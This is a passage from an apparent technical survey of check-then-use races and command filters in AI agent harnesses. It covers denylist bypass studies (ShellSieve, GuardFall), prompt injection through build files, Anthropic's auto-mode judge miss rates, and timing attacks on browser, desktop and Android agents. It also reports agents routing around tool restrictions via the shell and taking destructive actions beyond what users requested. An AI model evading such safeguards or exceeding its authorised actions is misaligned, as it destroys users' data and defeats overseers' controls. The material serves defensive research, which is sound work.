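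Garfinkel encountered another problem with stale information in Janus, which kept its own record of the network protocol each of a program's descriptors used. Although other processes can't redirect a program's descriptor, the program itself can reassign the number to a different connection, and Janus's developers had overlooked a system call that does this. When a program used that call, the record became wrong and Janus allowed a connection that its policy prohibited. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code, and nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. Garfinkel's remedy was to query the kernel for what the descriptor referred to instead of keeping a separate record.

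To check paths reliably, Janus resolves them inside the kernel, after the kernel has copied the text into its own memory. Light Blue Touchpaper recommends a similar approach, with security checks built into the kernel, as in the Linux Security Modules framework, so that the kernel can check the object it is about to use. OpenBSD, the operating-system project that included Systrace, eventually came to view Systrace unfavorably. A 2015 OpenBSD slide lists TOCTOU problems with pointers among Systrace's defects and counts only one success, a sandbox for the login stage of the remote-access program OpenSSH.

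Linux now has a similar facility called seccomp user notification, part of the kernel's seccomp feature for filtering system calls. Ordinary seccomp filters examine only the numbers passed with a call and can't follow pointers, so they avoid this race but can't check a path. With user notification, the kernel pauses a call while a supervising program decides how to handle it. The supervisor can read the path from the paused program's memory, but if it lets the call continue, the kernel reads that memory again. The Linux manual therefore warns against using the mechanism to make security decisions about a call. A supervisor can avoid the second read by copying the path, opening the file itself and passing the resulting descriptor to the program, but an error in the code that does this could create a new flaw.

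### Opening first and checking the opened file

The simplest remedy for the file race is to open the file before checking it. The harness opens the path once, queries the kernel about the file behind the descriptor, and reads or writes through that same descriptor only if the file is acceptable. If someone redirects the path in the meantime, the descriptor still refers to the file the harness checked. Claude Code's file tools apply part of this idea by confirming, when they open a file, that the path still resolves to the file they checked.

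However, opening a file can itself do damage. According to a 1994 message on the security mailing list Bugtraq, a program may create a file where the user has no right to create one, and deleting it afterwards may be too late. Opening some devices also has side effects, such as rewinding a tape. This remedy therefore suits existing, ordinary files better than new files or devices.

The permissions stored with a file may also be insufficient for the decision. Dean and Hu observe that a user may have permission to read a file but not to enter one of the folders above it, and the file's own permissions do not include that restriction.

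A descriptor fixes which file the harness will use but not what the file contains, so another process may still edit a script after the harness checks it and before the harness runs it. If the harness checks the script through a descriptor but then gives the shell its path, the shell looks up the path again, and the path may by then lead to a different file.

### Keeping a path inside one folder

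Agents often have permission to work on any file in a project but none outside it. Checking the text of a path does not enforce this, because a symbolic link inside the project may lead elsewhere and may change after the check. Since 2020, Linux has offered a system call, `openat2`, that can enforce the limit during the lookup:

1. The harness opens the project folder once and keeps its descriptor.
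2. It gives `openat2` that descriptor, a path relative to the folder, and an option requiring the path to stay beneath it.
3. The kernel follows the path and refuses to open the file if any step leads out of the folder, including through a symbolic link.

The kernel checks the location as it opens the file, so there is no gap between the two steps. If folders move during the lookup and the kernel can't confirm that the path stayed inside the allowed folder, the call fails and the harness can try again.

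The option does not guarantee that the harness opens the intended file. Another process can still swap one project file for another. A hard link, which is an additional name for an existing file, can also give an outside file a name inside the folder. By default, the lookup may enter another file system attached inside the folder, although a further option prevents this. Restricting lookups to the folder may also break projects that rely on links to a shared folder elsewhere.

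The protection applies only to calls that use the option, so it does not restrict a test program that opens files itself.

### Joining the check to the use

A more general remedy is to make the check part of the action. For setuid programs, Borisov and colleagues recommend starting a second process, permanently removing its extra privileges, and having it open the file. The kernel checks the user's own permissions when it opens the file. If that succeeds, the second process passes the file descriptor back to the original program. This took 135 microseconds on their Linux machine, compared with 30 for Dean and Hu's scheme with seven extra rounds and 3 for the unsafe check. The additional delay is insignificant for an agent that waits seconds for a language model.

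Browsers have no comparable operation, but Jiang and colleagues propose one. An agent would submit an action with a precondition, such as the button's identity and a digest (a short value calculated from data) of its relevant properties. The browser would perform the action only if the precondition still held, and would otherwise return an error so that the agent could look at the page again. They also propose briefly freezing the relevant part of the page.

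In the meantime, they built a monitor that records changes to the page while the model is deciding and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. The monitor leaves a window of about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click. They argue that an attacker would struggle to exploit this window because the model's planning time varies and the attacker cannot observe it. The window is much smaller than before, but Dean and Hu also relied on an attacker not knowing when to act, and Borisov and colleagues' result is a good reason not to treat unpredictable timing as a guarantee.

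Combining two tool calls into one has a similar limitation. Lilienthal and Hong fuse a tool that checks something with the tool that acts on it, which removes the model's reasoning step between them. This narrows the gap between check and action, but closes it only if the underlying system also performs both as one operation.

Even an atomic operation enforces only the conditions it includes. For example, when the kernel opens a file, it can check that a developer has permission to overwrite it, but not whether the developer still wants to.

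### Checking and running a private copy

Sometimes a check takes too long to combine with the action in a single step, for example when a person has to read a script. The harness can then copy the necessary files to a place where the agent and its processes cannot write, check the copy, and run the command on that copy. Changes to the original files then no longer affect the command.

The copying must finish before the check begins. If files change during copying, the copy may mix an old version of one file with a new version of another. The tests may then fail, but the files that run are still the ones the harness checked.

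Tests often need to write files, so the copy can't be entirely read-only. The harness can protect the scripts and provide a separate folder for output. But if the command reads its own output as instructions for a later step, a check made at the start can't have examined those instructions. The command may also download data or use programs and settings outside the copy, which a snapshot of the project folder doesn't cover.

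Copying the results back to the original project creates another race. Suppose an agent formats the code in its private copy while the developer edits the original. If the harness copies everything back, it overwrites the developer's changes. It therefore has to check that the original files haven't changed since it copied them, and perform the check and the replacement as one atomic operation.

### Tying an approval to a hash

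A developer's approval normally refers to the text of a command. It could instead refer to exactly what will run, by means of a cryptographic hash, a digest designed so that nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same value. The hash would serve as a precondition, like the digest in Jiang and colleagues' proposed browser operation. The procedure would be as follows:

1. The harness makes a private copy of everything the approval should cover: the program, its arguments, the working folder, the environment variables, and the scripts and settings the command will read.
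2. It calculates a hash of this material in a fixed order and presents the material to the developer.
3. If the developer approves, it stores the hash with the approval.
4. Before each run, it makes a new private copy and calculates the hash again.
5. If the values match, it runs the command from that copy. Otherwise it asks for a new approval.

The copy is essential because hashing the original files and then running them only moves the race to a later point. Another process can still change the files between the two steps.

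The approval also covers only the material in the hash. A hash of the words `npm test` would be the same for every project. Adding `package.json` to the hash would detect a change to the test script's definition, but not to a test file or library that the script loads. Listing every relevant file can be difficult because a program may decide what to load while it is running. The hash cannot include data that the command downloads during the run unless the harness fetches it beforehand and makes the program use the saved version.

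Matching hashes show that the material is unchanged, but unchanged material can still be unsafe. If a developer approves a malicious script without reading it, the script's hash will still match at the next check.

The main practical drawback is that legitimate changes also invalidate the approval. A coding agent may edit a file and run the tests dozens of times in an hour. If the hash covers the whole project, every edit leads to another prompt, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that developers would become less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A narrower hash could cover only the test command's definition and settings, which change less often. The agent could then edit and test freely under one approval, but it could also put harmful code in a test file without triggering a new prompt. The harness would therefore have to rely on a sandbox to limit what that code can do.

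## Measurements of command filters in use

Chen and Lin studied how often denylists have omissions like the missing `cp` in the `.env` list. They collected 1,709 denylists from public GitHub projects and searched each one for commands its author had overlooked.

### An automated search for missing commands

Chen and Lin found 24,453 repositories with a denylist for Claude Code and chose 1,000 of them at random. They added 573 lists for OpenCode and 136 for Codex, where the feature was still experimental. The three groups add up to 1,709 lists, although one passage of the paper gives the total as 1,731. The lists contain 13,332 rules, about eight each. Most of the lists come from small projects: 1,629 belong to repositories with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and only 11 to repositories with 1,000 or more.

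To test the lists, Chen and Lin built ShellSieve, a program in which a language model suggests ways around a list and a sandbox checks whether they work. It covers seven operations: printing a file's contents, writing to a file, creating, deleting or copying one, and changing its permissions or its owner. For each command, it follows three steps:

1. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the command's documentation and proposes arguments with which the command would perform one of the operations.
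2. ShellSieve runs the proposal in the sandbox on a new test file and checks the effect. To test reading, it puts a random token in the file, and the proposal passes only if the token appears in the output.
3. If the proposal fails, the model receives the error message and can revise its proposal up to five times.

ShellSieve determines which operations each denylist targets by examining what the refused commands can do. It also examines what the programs installed on a standard Debian Linux system can do. A program counts as a bypass if it can perform a targeted operation and the denylist allows it.

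Language models sometimes invent options that do not exist, but these fail when ShellSieve runs them, so the reported bypasses work. Chen and Lin treat their results as a lower bound because the model may have missed other bypasses. The search took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so an attacker who had read a project's denylist could easily afford to do the same.

### Most lists miss at least one command

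Of the lists that target a given operation, 69.0% to 98.6% miss at least one command that performs it, depending on the operation. The rate was at least 46.2% for every operation with each of the three agents, and at least 44.4% at every level of project popularity. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest rate for four of the seven operations, but that group has only 11 lists, so a single list shifts the rate by at least nine percentage points.

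Chen and Lin also counted how many commands an author would have to add to block each operation completely:

| Operation | Fewest additions | Mean | Most additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change the owner | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |

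A list would need 180 additions on average, and as many as 603, to fully cover the operations it targets. Chen and Lin report 217 missing entries for reading alone, but their analysis of versatile commands covers only 144 commands, so some of the additions may be different ways of using one program. Either way, few developers would write that many rules by hand.

The percentages describe protection against an attacker who knows the list and needs only one gap. They are less informative about accidents, because an agent that makes a mistake will probably use a common command such as `rm` or `cat`, which is more likely to be on the list than an obscure alternative. An incomplete list can therefore still stop many accidents.

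The study also leaves out network effects, so it did not test whether a list prevents an agent from uploading passwords. All the measurements come from one Debian image, and a Mac or a stripped-down container would have different programs. Inferring a list author's intent from the rules can also mislead. A rule against `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, makes a list count as targeting deletion even if its author worried only about losing whole folders.

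### Why authors leave commands out

Chen and Lin tested three possible explanations. Authors might not know that a command exists, might leave a versatile command off the list because it has harmless uses, or might not realise that a command they know can perform the operation.

To test whether ignorance explained the bypasses, the researchers ranked commands by popularity among Debian users. Less popular commands were more likely to be bypasses, as the explanation predicts, and the relationship was statistically significant. The paper contradicts itself about deletion, reporting in one sentence that popularity made essentially no difference and in another that the pattern held for all seven operations.

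The evidence for deliberate omission is weaker. Commands that perform several of the operations bypassed a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one (p = 0.006). But Chen and Lin added up the bypasses across all seven operations, so a versatile command had more chances to bypass each list. The difference could appear even if nobody left a command out on purpose.

They rejected the remaining explanation, hidden function, after checking the TLDR pages, which are short community-written summaries of what commands commonly do. If filter authors had overlooked commands because their functions were obscure, bypasses should have been more common among commands whose summaries do not mention the operation. Instead, 40.1% of the commands whose summaries mentioned the operation were bypasses, compared with 5.7% of the others.

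Part of that gap is unsurprising, since a command whose summary mentions deleting files is much more likely to be able to delete them. The groups may also differ greatly in size, so the percentages do not show which one contains more bypasses in total. They do show that the documentation for many of the missing commands openly describes the operation, so an author could find those commands by searching it, as ShellSieve does.

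Professional developers make similar omissions. Chen and Lin found that Claude Code's built-in list of code-running commands left out a standard tool that can also run code, and they reported the omission to Anthropic.

### Rules that fail to match

ShellSieve assumes that a rule always matches the commands it names. *GuardFall*, published on 30 June 2026 by the AI security vendor Adversa AI, reports that this assumption often failed in tests of eleven popular open-source agents.

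The researchers copied each agent's code at a recorded version and looked for a filter that checks shell commands. They tested each filter they found with 13 to 23 harmful commands, some disguised in ways that Bash reverses during expansion and others using destructive options of ordinary tools. They then ran complete agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, placed malicious instructions in material such as README and build files, and checked whether a marker file had changed.

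Ten of the eleven agents failed, but they failed in different ways:

| Design | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match patterns against the original text | Hermes, OpenCode, Goose | Most test commands passed, including 16 of 16 for OpenCode and 22 of 23 for Goose |
| Split the command into words, then match its text | Roo-Code, Cline with its optional filter | 4 of 18 passed for Roo-Code and 2 of 13 for Cline's stricter setting |
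| Rely on the user's approval, with no filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once automatic execution is on |
| Run commands in a container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The host stayed safe by default but not with the container off |
| Normalise the command before judging it | Continue | None of 21 bypass attempts ran without approval |

Omer Ben Simon, Adversa AI's lead researcher, told SecurityWeek that ten agents leave the gap open and one closes it. However, only five of the ten had a filter that the tests defeated. Three had no filter, and the two container-based agents protected the host until someone turned the protection off.

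The attacks also depended on the model's behavior and the user's settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably refused a direct request to run a destructive command, but issued the same command when it appeared to be a routine part of the project. The command ran without human review only if the agent was executing commands automatically or the user had disabled its container. Adversa AI argues that both settings are common in automated build systems, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. It tested only one model, so others might issue such commands more or less often.

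Adversa AI reports no fixes or replies from the agents' maintainers. Its scores apply to the versions it copied, and later versions may behave differently.

### What Continue does before it matches a rule

Continue, the agent that held, processes a command in five steps:

1. It splits the command into words as a shell would, removing quotation marks.
2. It asks the user for approval if any word contains a variable.
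3. It extracts commands embedded in other commands and judges them too. The whole command can't receive a more lenient verdict than the commands inside it.
4. It asks for approval if a pipeline ends in an interpreter such as Bash or Python.
5. It refuses commands that match a list of known destructive patterns, even if the user's own rules allow them.

In a complete test inside a code editor, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 harmful commands. When the test was repeated in Continue's command-line version with automatic approval on, 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run. Continue blocked only the six that matched its patterns for destructive commands.

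Most of the protection in the editor therefore came from approval prompts, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. Continue also requires approval for many harmless commands, including any that use a variable to refer to the home folder, so developers see more prompts and have more reason to turn them off. Adversa AI acknowledges this problem but offers no solution.

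Adversa AI nevertheless calls Continue's design sound, which seems too strong. The list of destructive patterns is a denylist, so Chen and Lin's findings apply to it, and Adversa AI concedes that the design still misses some harmful commands. Normalisation also would not reveal the attack in Adversa AI's main example. An attacker changes a project's build file so that running the tests deletes the developer's cloud credentials, and the agent then runs `make test`. As with `npm test`, the command itself contains nothing harmful.

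ShellSieve finds incomplete lists, while GuardFall finds faulty matching. OpenCode had both problems, the first in its users' lists and the second in its matching, and fixing one would not fix the other.

The percentages from the two studies are not comparable. Chen and Lin counted lists with at least one gap, while Adversa AI counted how many test commands passed each filter, and it had chosen those commands because they were likely to pass.

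### Harm that users have reported

Neither study measures how often a faulty filter leads to damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Before designing a file system for agents, they reviewed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Most come from GitHub issues, and others come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government vulnerability database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

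Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrating its effect. The researchers labelled 100 of the reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work by hand.

Limits in the harness contributed to 218 reports, mistakes by the model to 168, and the user's approval to 105. Many reports had more than one cause. Within the harness category, 147 reports involved a safeguard that failed:

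- In 77, the agent used the shell to get around a restriction on another tool. For example, if the harness refused to open a file with its reading tool, the agent could print the file with a shell command.
- In 52, a command filter judged the text of a command and missed its effect.
- In 41, a sandbox blocked legitimate work or left valuable files exposed inside its boundary.

Filters that misjudged a command contributed to about 18% of the reports. In 80 reports, the user had automatically approved the agent's actions, so even a perfect list of commands that require approval would not have helped.

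Attackers caused relatively few of the problems. Prompt injection contributed to 21 reports, while the model chose a wrong action in 130. In one case that involved no attacker, an agent tried to delete a file named with a tilde, the character that Bash expands to the user's home folder. The agent did not escape the tilde, so Bash deleted the home folder. A check that treated the tilde as an ordinary filename would have approved the command.

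Data could not be fully recovered in 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks for which the researchers could determine whether recovery was possible.

The review is better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often they fail, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a problem, and people are more likely to report a lost home folder than a damaged configuration file. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but without usage figures these counts do not show that Claude Code is more dangerous.

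Zhong and colleagues counted 120 default rules in Codex, implemented in 4,700 lines of code, and 122 in VS Code Copilot, implemented in 5,600 lines. OpenCode had only ten rules and Cursor had none. Some of the reported failures occurred despite large rule sets, which suggests that vendors have not simply neglected their filters.

### Language models as judges

Anthropic's auto mode is the best-measured model-based judge. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

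The judge in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the judge's decision, and tool results because they may contain injected instructions. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision. File edits inside the project skip the judge.

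In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the complete judge:

| Test set | Error | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

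The second stage removes most false alarms but also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic accepted this because a judge that stopped one harmless action in twelve would constantly interrupt developers.

The 17% miss rate matters most for everyday use because it comes from mistakes that agents really made. The judge missed nine of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes to the code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A denylist misses harmful commands that no rule names, whereas a judge can detect such commands but still misinterpret what the user wanted.

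A human reviewer would not necessarily catch the remaining mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of them.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the judge in response to some of the attacks, its miss rate across all of them fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the stronger judge caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied.

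In another commissioned test, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. This result is weaker evidence about the judge than the previous one, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly every attack without it. The average success rate against them was only 0.09% with neither the judge nor any other additional safeguard.

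The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more useful for this purpose. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% in Auto-review mode, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version of that mode. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of coding agents, has asked for more independent confirmation of the Claude result.

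### Judging effects instead of text

A judge that receives only the command and the conversation may be unable to recognise a harmful build file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to remove old build output and recompile a project. The agent runs `make clean && make`, which deletes only the build output in one project, but in another the build file makes it delete the source code and its version history.

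The Caper system runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. It saves a snapshot of the container, disables network access, and records the system calls that the command and its child processes make. It condenses the recording into a report of changed files, attempted connections, printed output and any passwords or keys the command read. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason so it can try something safer.

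Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode and the command checker CARE. Of the 682 tasks from SABER, a set of development requests that can lead to harm, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems.

The difference was larger on 102 tasks that hid a destructive action inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the existing systems. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked only one of the 102 safe versions. Judges that relied on text tended to block both the dangerous and safe versions. Giving a judge a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while giving it the observed effects reduced both.

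Wu and colleagues built the hidden-tool test set themselves, and its tasks suit Caper particularly well. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its judge instead of Anthropic's, so the comparison does not measure the product Claude Code users have. Each system attempted each task only once. SABER is the fairer test because other researchers created it, although Wu and colleagues revised its scoring to correct errors. Caper still had the lowest rate of harm under the original scoring.

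Running a command first is safe only if Caper can undo what the command does. Restoring a snapshot can recover a deleted source file, but it can't withdraw an email or reverse a change to a remote database. Caper therefore blocks the network, so a command meant to publish a package or update a remote service still needs a decision before it takes effect.

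## Experiments on races in agents

Researchers have only recently begun to test AI agents for TOCTOU flaws. Rashidi's survey covers 39 papers, two of which are in its category for such races. Lilienthal and Hong studied the gap between consecutive tool calls, and Jiang and colleagues studied the gap within a single action, between looking at a web page and clicking on it. Other experiments from 2026 cover desktops, phones, approvals and groups of agents that share files.

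### Races between tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong built their test set, TOCTOU-Bench, from AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks in which an agent uses simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. A race needs a check and a later use, so they dropped every task that takes fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then read the reference solution for each task, the sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo gives as correct. They labelled a task vulnerable if an early call reads something and a later call assumes it has not changed. By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks are vulnerable.

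In one task, the agent has to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about her coffee mug and reply there that the mug is in the meeting room. Someone could rename the channel, or Alice could find the mug, before the agent replies.

The labels mark places where a race could happen. Nobody changed a message or a bank balance while the agent worked, so 56 out of 66 is not a success rate for attacks. The labels also don't measure how much harm a race would do. A late reply about a mug does none, but a payment to an account number that has changed since the agent read it could be costly. A high share is to be expected, because most useful tasks involve reading something and then acting on it.

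### Rewording, monitoring and fusing

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences with GPT-4o as the agent's model. In one, prompt rewriting, a language model rewords the user's request before the agent makes a plan. For example, "check if the file exists and then open it" becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe plan became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong think the effect was small because the requests were so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools. A more basic obstacle is that an agent can combine a check with an action only if one of its tools does both.

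Their second defence, state integrity monitoring, looks for risky pairs of tool calls. GPT-4o first reads the tools' descriptions and labels each ordered pair that could form a check and a dependent use. The monitor then follows the agent's calls as it runs and halts the agent before it completes a labelled pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences but only 14% of those the agent planned itself. Tool descriptions do not show whether the second call depends on the first in a particular task, whereas the hand labels took the user's request and the whole plan into account.

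Lilienthal and Hong also give the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a detector separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.62 for the reference sequences and 0.57 for the agent's own. For a detector that answers only yes or no, the area equals

(detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2.

The monitor's detection rate of 14% and area of 0.57 therefore imply that it raised almost no false alarms. But only about ten of the tasks were safe, so it had few chances to raise one.

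Tool fusing, which combines a labelled pair of tools into one, cut the average gap between the calls in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

The published logs give reason to doubt how much fusing tools helps. In the coffee-mug task, the agent listed the channels, read their messages and wrote its reply before the harness replaced the sending tool with a fused tool, which listed the channels again and sent the reply. The model had chosen the channel and the wording from its earlier reading, which was by then almost a second old. Lilienthal and Hong describe no step that compares the new listing with the old one. Without that comparison, fusing shortens the time between the two calls but not the time between the agent reading the information and acting on it.

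### What fell from 12% to 8%

Lilienthal and Hong report that the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of tool calls an agent actually makes) containing vulnerabilities fell from 12% to 8% with all three defences on. They give no counts, and the percentages are hard to reconcile with their hand labels, which marked 55 of 66 plans (83%) as vulnerable before rewriting and 53 (80%) afterwards.

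Out of 66 tasks, 12% is eight tasks and 8% is about five. Eight is also 14% of 56, which matches the monitor's detection rate on the agent's own plans. The percentages may therefore count only the trajectories flagged by the monitor, though this is a guess. If so, the monitor raised about three fewer alarms after the requests were reworded. Because it misses six of every seven vulnerable sequences, we can't tell whether those three races disappeared or became harder to detect.

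### Pages that change before the click

Jiang and colleagues changed web pages while agents were working on them. Their benchmark, DynWeb, has nine purpose-built pages that change on a fixed schedule and five cases on real websites. They tested ten open-source agents that can operate a browser.

| What changes | Purpose-built pages | Real websites | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up, a rotating advertisement, an advertisement that loads late | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon | 7 of 10 |
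| Data | A ticket price, a share price, remaining stock, an auction bid | Live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, a shared Google Sheet | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | A one-time password, a CAPTCHA with a time limit | None | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed all five layout cases and failed the remaining nine.

Those three agents act on page elements instead of screen positions. A browser stores a page as a tree of elements, such as links and buttons, and an agent can tell the browser to click a particular one. If an advertisement pushes a button down the page, the click still reaches the button. If the button disappears, the action usually fails without hitting anything else. An agent that clicks at a position activates whatever is there at the time. Midscene, which reads the page's structure but clicks at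 positions, failed every layout case. How an agent acts therefore seems to matter more here than how it observes the page.

Acting on elements doesn't help with a ticket whose price rises from $500 to $700, because the "Buy" button is still the same element. To catch the change, the agent would have to read the price again as part of the purchase.

The failures differ in seriousness. An agent that buys the $700 ticket breaks the user's instruction to pay no more than $600. In the two live-price cases, the agent only had to report a price, and it failed if the price moved before it answered. A person reading the price aloud could fail in the same way. An expired password leads to a rejected login, although an agent that keeps retrying may never finish. Jiang and colleagues scored whether the mismatch occurred, not the harm that might follow.

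### Validating the page before each action

Jiang and colleagues tested the page monitor described earlier as a remedy. It uses two standard browser features that notify a script when elements, their text or their sizes change. If the monitor has recorded a change since the agent observed the page, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user.

They added the monitor to OpenAI's sample computer-use agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as a failure if any run went wrong. Without the monitor, all 14 cases failed, whether or not the system prompt warned the agent about page updates. With the monitor, none failed. It added less than 0.05 seconds to each cycle, while the model's reasoning took 5 to 15 seconds.

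These runs mainly test changes that arrive while the model is planning, when the monitor is recording. They say little about changes in the remaining 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click, so Jiang and colleagues tested that interval separately. They first worked out an attacker's chances in a simple model. If the planning time is equally likely to be anything from a to b seconds, and the remaining window lasts w seconds, an attacker who schedules one page change succeeds with a probability of at most

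w / (b − a).

The researchers estimated that planning took 10 to 15 seconds, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%, about 26 successes in 1,000 trials. A change scheduled at 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and a change at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of 1,000, so real planning times probably did not follow the model's assumptions. The results are encouraging, but they apply to an attacker who has to guess the moment from a clock, not to one who can detect when the check takes place.

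### Desktops and phones

An agent that controls a desktop has a similar gap between taking a screenshot and clicking. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this gap on ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it averaged 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click. It compares the area around the target and the rest of the screen with the first screenshot, and also checks for suspicious new windows. With Claude as the agent's model, it stopped the action in all 180 trials in which an attacker visibly changed the screen. It stopped the action in only one of the 45 trials in which the attacker changed a web page without altering its appearance, and it did so because of unrelated movement on the screen. Comparing screenshots therefore cannot replace checks inside the browser,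 although those checks miss windows that another program places on top.

Xu's attacker can already run programs in the user's desktop session and could often read or delete the user's files directly, so the race may add little. Such races are more worrying on Android, where the system normally keeps apps apart. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), whose paper is also called *Mind the Gap*, tested six Android agents and found gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds. An app with no sensitive permissions could redirect an agent's action to another app, and attacks that redirected a single action succeeded every time. Some agents pause for extra reasoning as a safety measure, which lengthened the gap and made the attack more reliable.

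### What a shorter window buys

Shortening the window greatly reduces accidental races. Suppose unrelated changes arrive at random, independently of the agent, at an average rate of λ per second. The chance that at least one arrives during a window of w seconds is

1 − e^(−λw).

With one change every ten seconds on average, λ is 0.1. For two separate tool calls, w is 1.70 seconds and the chance is 1 − e^(−0.17), or 15.6%. Fusing the tools reduces w to 0.07 seconds and the chance to 0.7%. The same formula gives the following results for the other windows:

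| Window | Length | Chance of a random change |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a browser action | About 10 s | 63% |
| Desktop screenshot to click | 6.51 s | 48% |
| Two separate tool calls | 1.70 s | 15.6% |
| Browser validation to click | 0.13 s | 1.3% |
| The two calls in a fused tool | 0.07 s | 0.7% |

The rate of 0.1 is only an illustration. Real changes tend to come in bursts, for example when a colleague edits several files at once, and many don't affect the agent's next action.

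The formula is little use for estimating an attacker's chances, because an attacker does not act independently of the agent. Someone who can detect the first call may be able to respond within 0.07 seconds, since Xu notes that opening a window or changing a web page takes only tens of milliseconds. An attacker may also get many attempts. Even at 0.7% each, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success.

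*Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) illustrates the difference with an experiment on an old flaw, since fixed, in runc, a program that sets up containers. runc checked a path and then used it, typically leaving a window of at most 28 millionths of a second. Random changes at the rate above would fall within that window about three times in a million, but the attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 runs, or 30%.

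Naeem and Henry also demonstrate a better way to test a defence. Their tool pauses the program just before the use, completes the attacker's change and lets the program continue. The vulnerable version failed in all 100 such runs. Without a pause, an attack that arrives too early or too late can make a vulnerable program look fixed. Two checkers that relied only on the outcome made this mistake more than 800 times. A similar test of the browser monitor would pause the agent between the final check and the click. It would show whether anything still protects the user if an attacker acts in that interval, though not how likely an attack is.

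### False alarms and stopped tasks

The page monitor prevents a wrong click by stopping the task, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks the agent still completed. They acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates can cause unnecessary alerts. The monitor ignores some cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, but does not check whether a recorded change affects the button the agent is about to click.

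On a busy page, the monitor could cancel many actions because of harmless changes. If it records one such change every ten seconds on average and the model plans for ten seconds, the monitor will cancel 63% of actions. A task with ten such actions would finish without an interruption about once in 22,000 attempts. Instead of alerting the user, an agent could look at the page again and make a new plan, but a page with live prices might never stay unchanged long enough for the agent to act.

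Xu reports no false alarms in 30 runs without an attacker, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The defence also cancels an action if more than 0.2% of the screen outside the target area changes noticeably. On a 1920-by-1080 screen, that is roughly the area of a square 64 pixels wide, so an ordinary notification or a playing video could stop the agent.

Checking only the values that matter should produce fewer false alarms. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a payment check that records the recipient and amount when the user approves. As the request leaves the browser, the system compares its recipient and amount with the recorded ones and cancels the payment if either differs. A new advertisement on the page would not cause a cancellation. However, someone has to decide in advance which values matter for each kind of action, and the check would miss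 a change to any other value.

### Approvals that outlast what they approved

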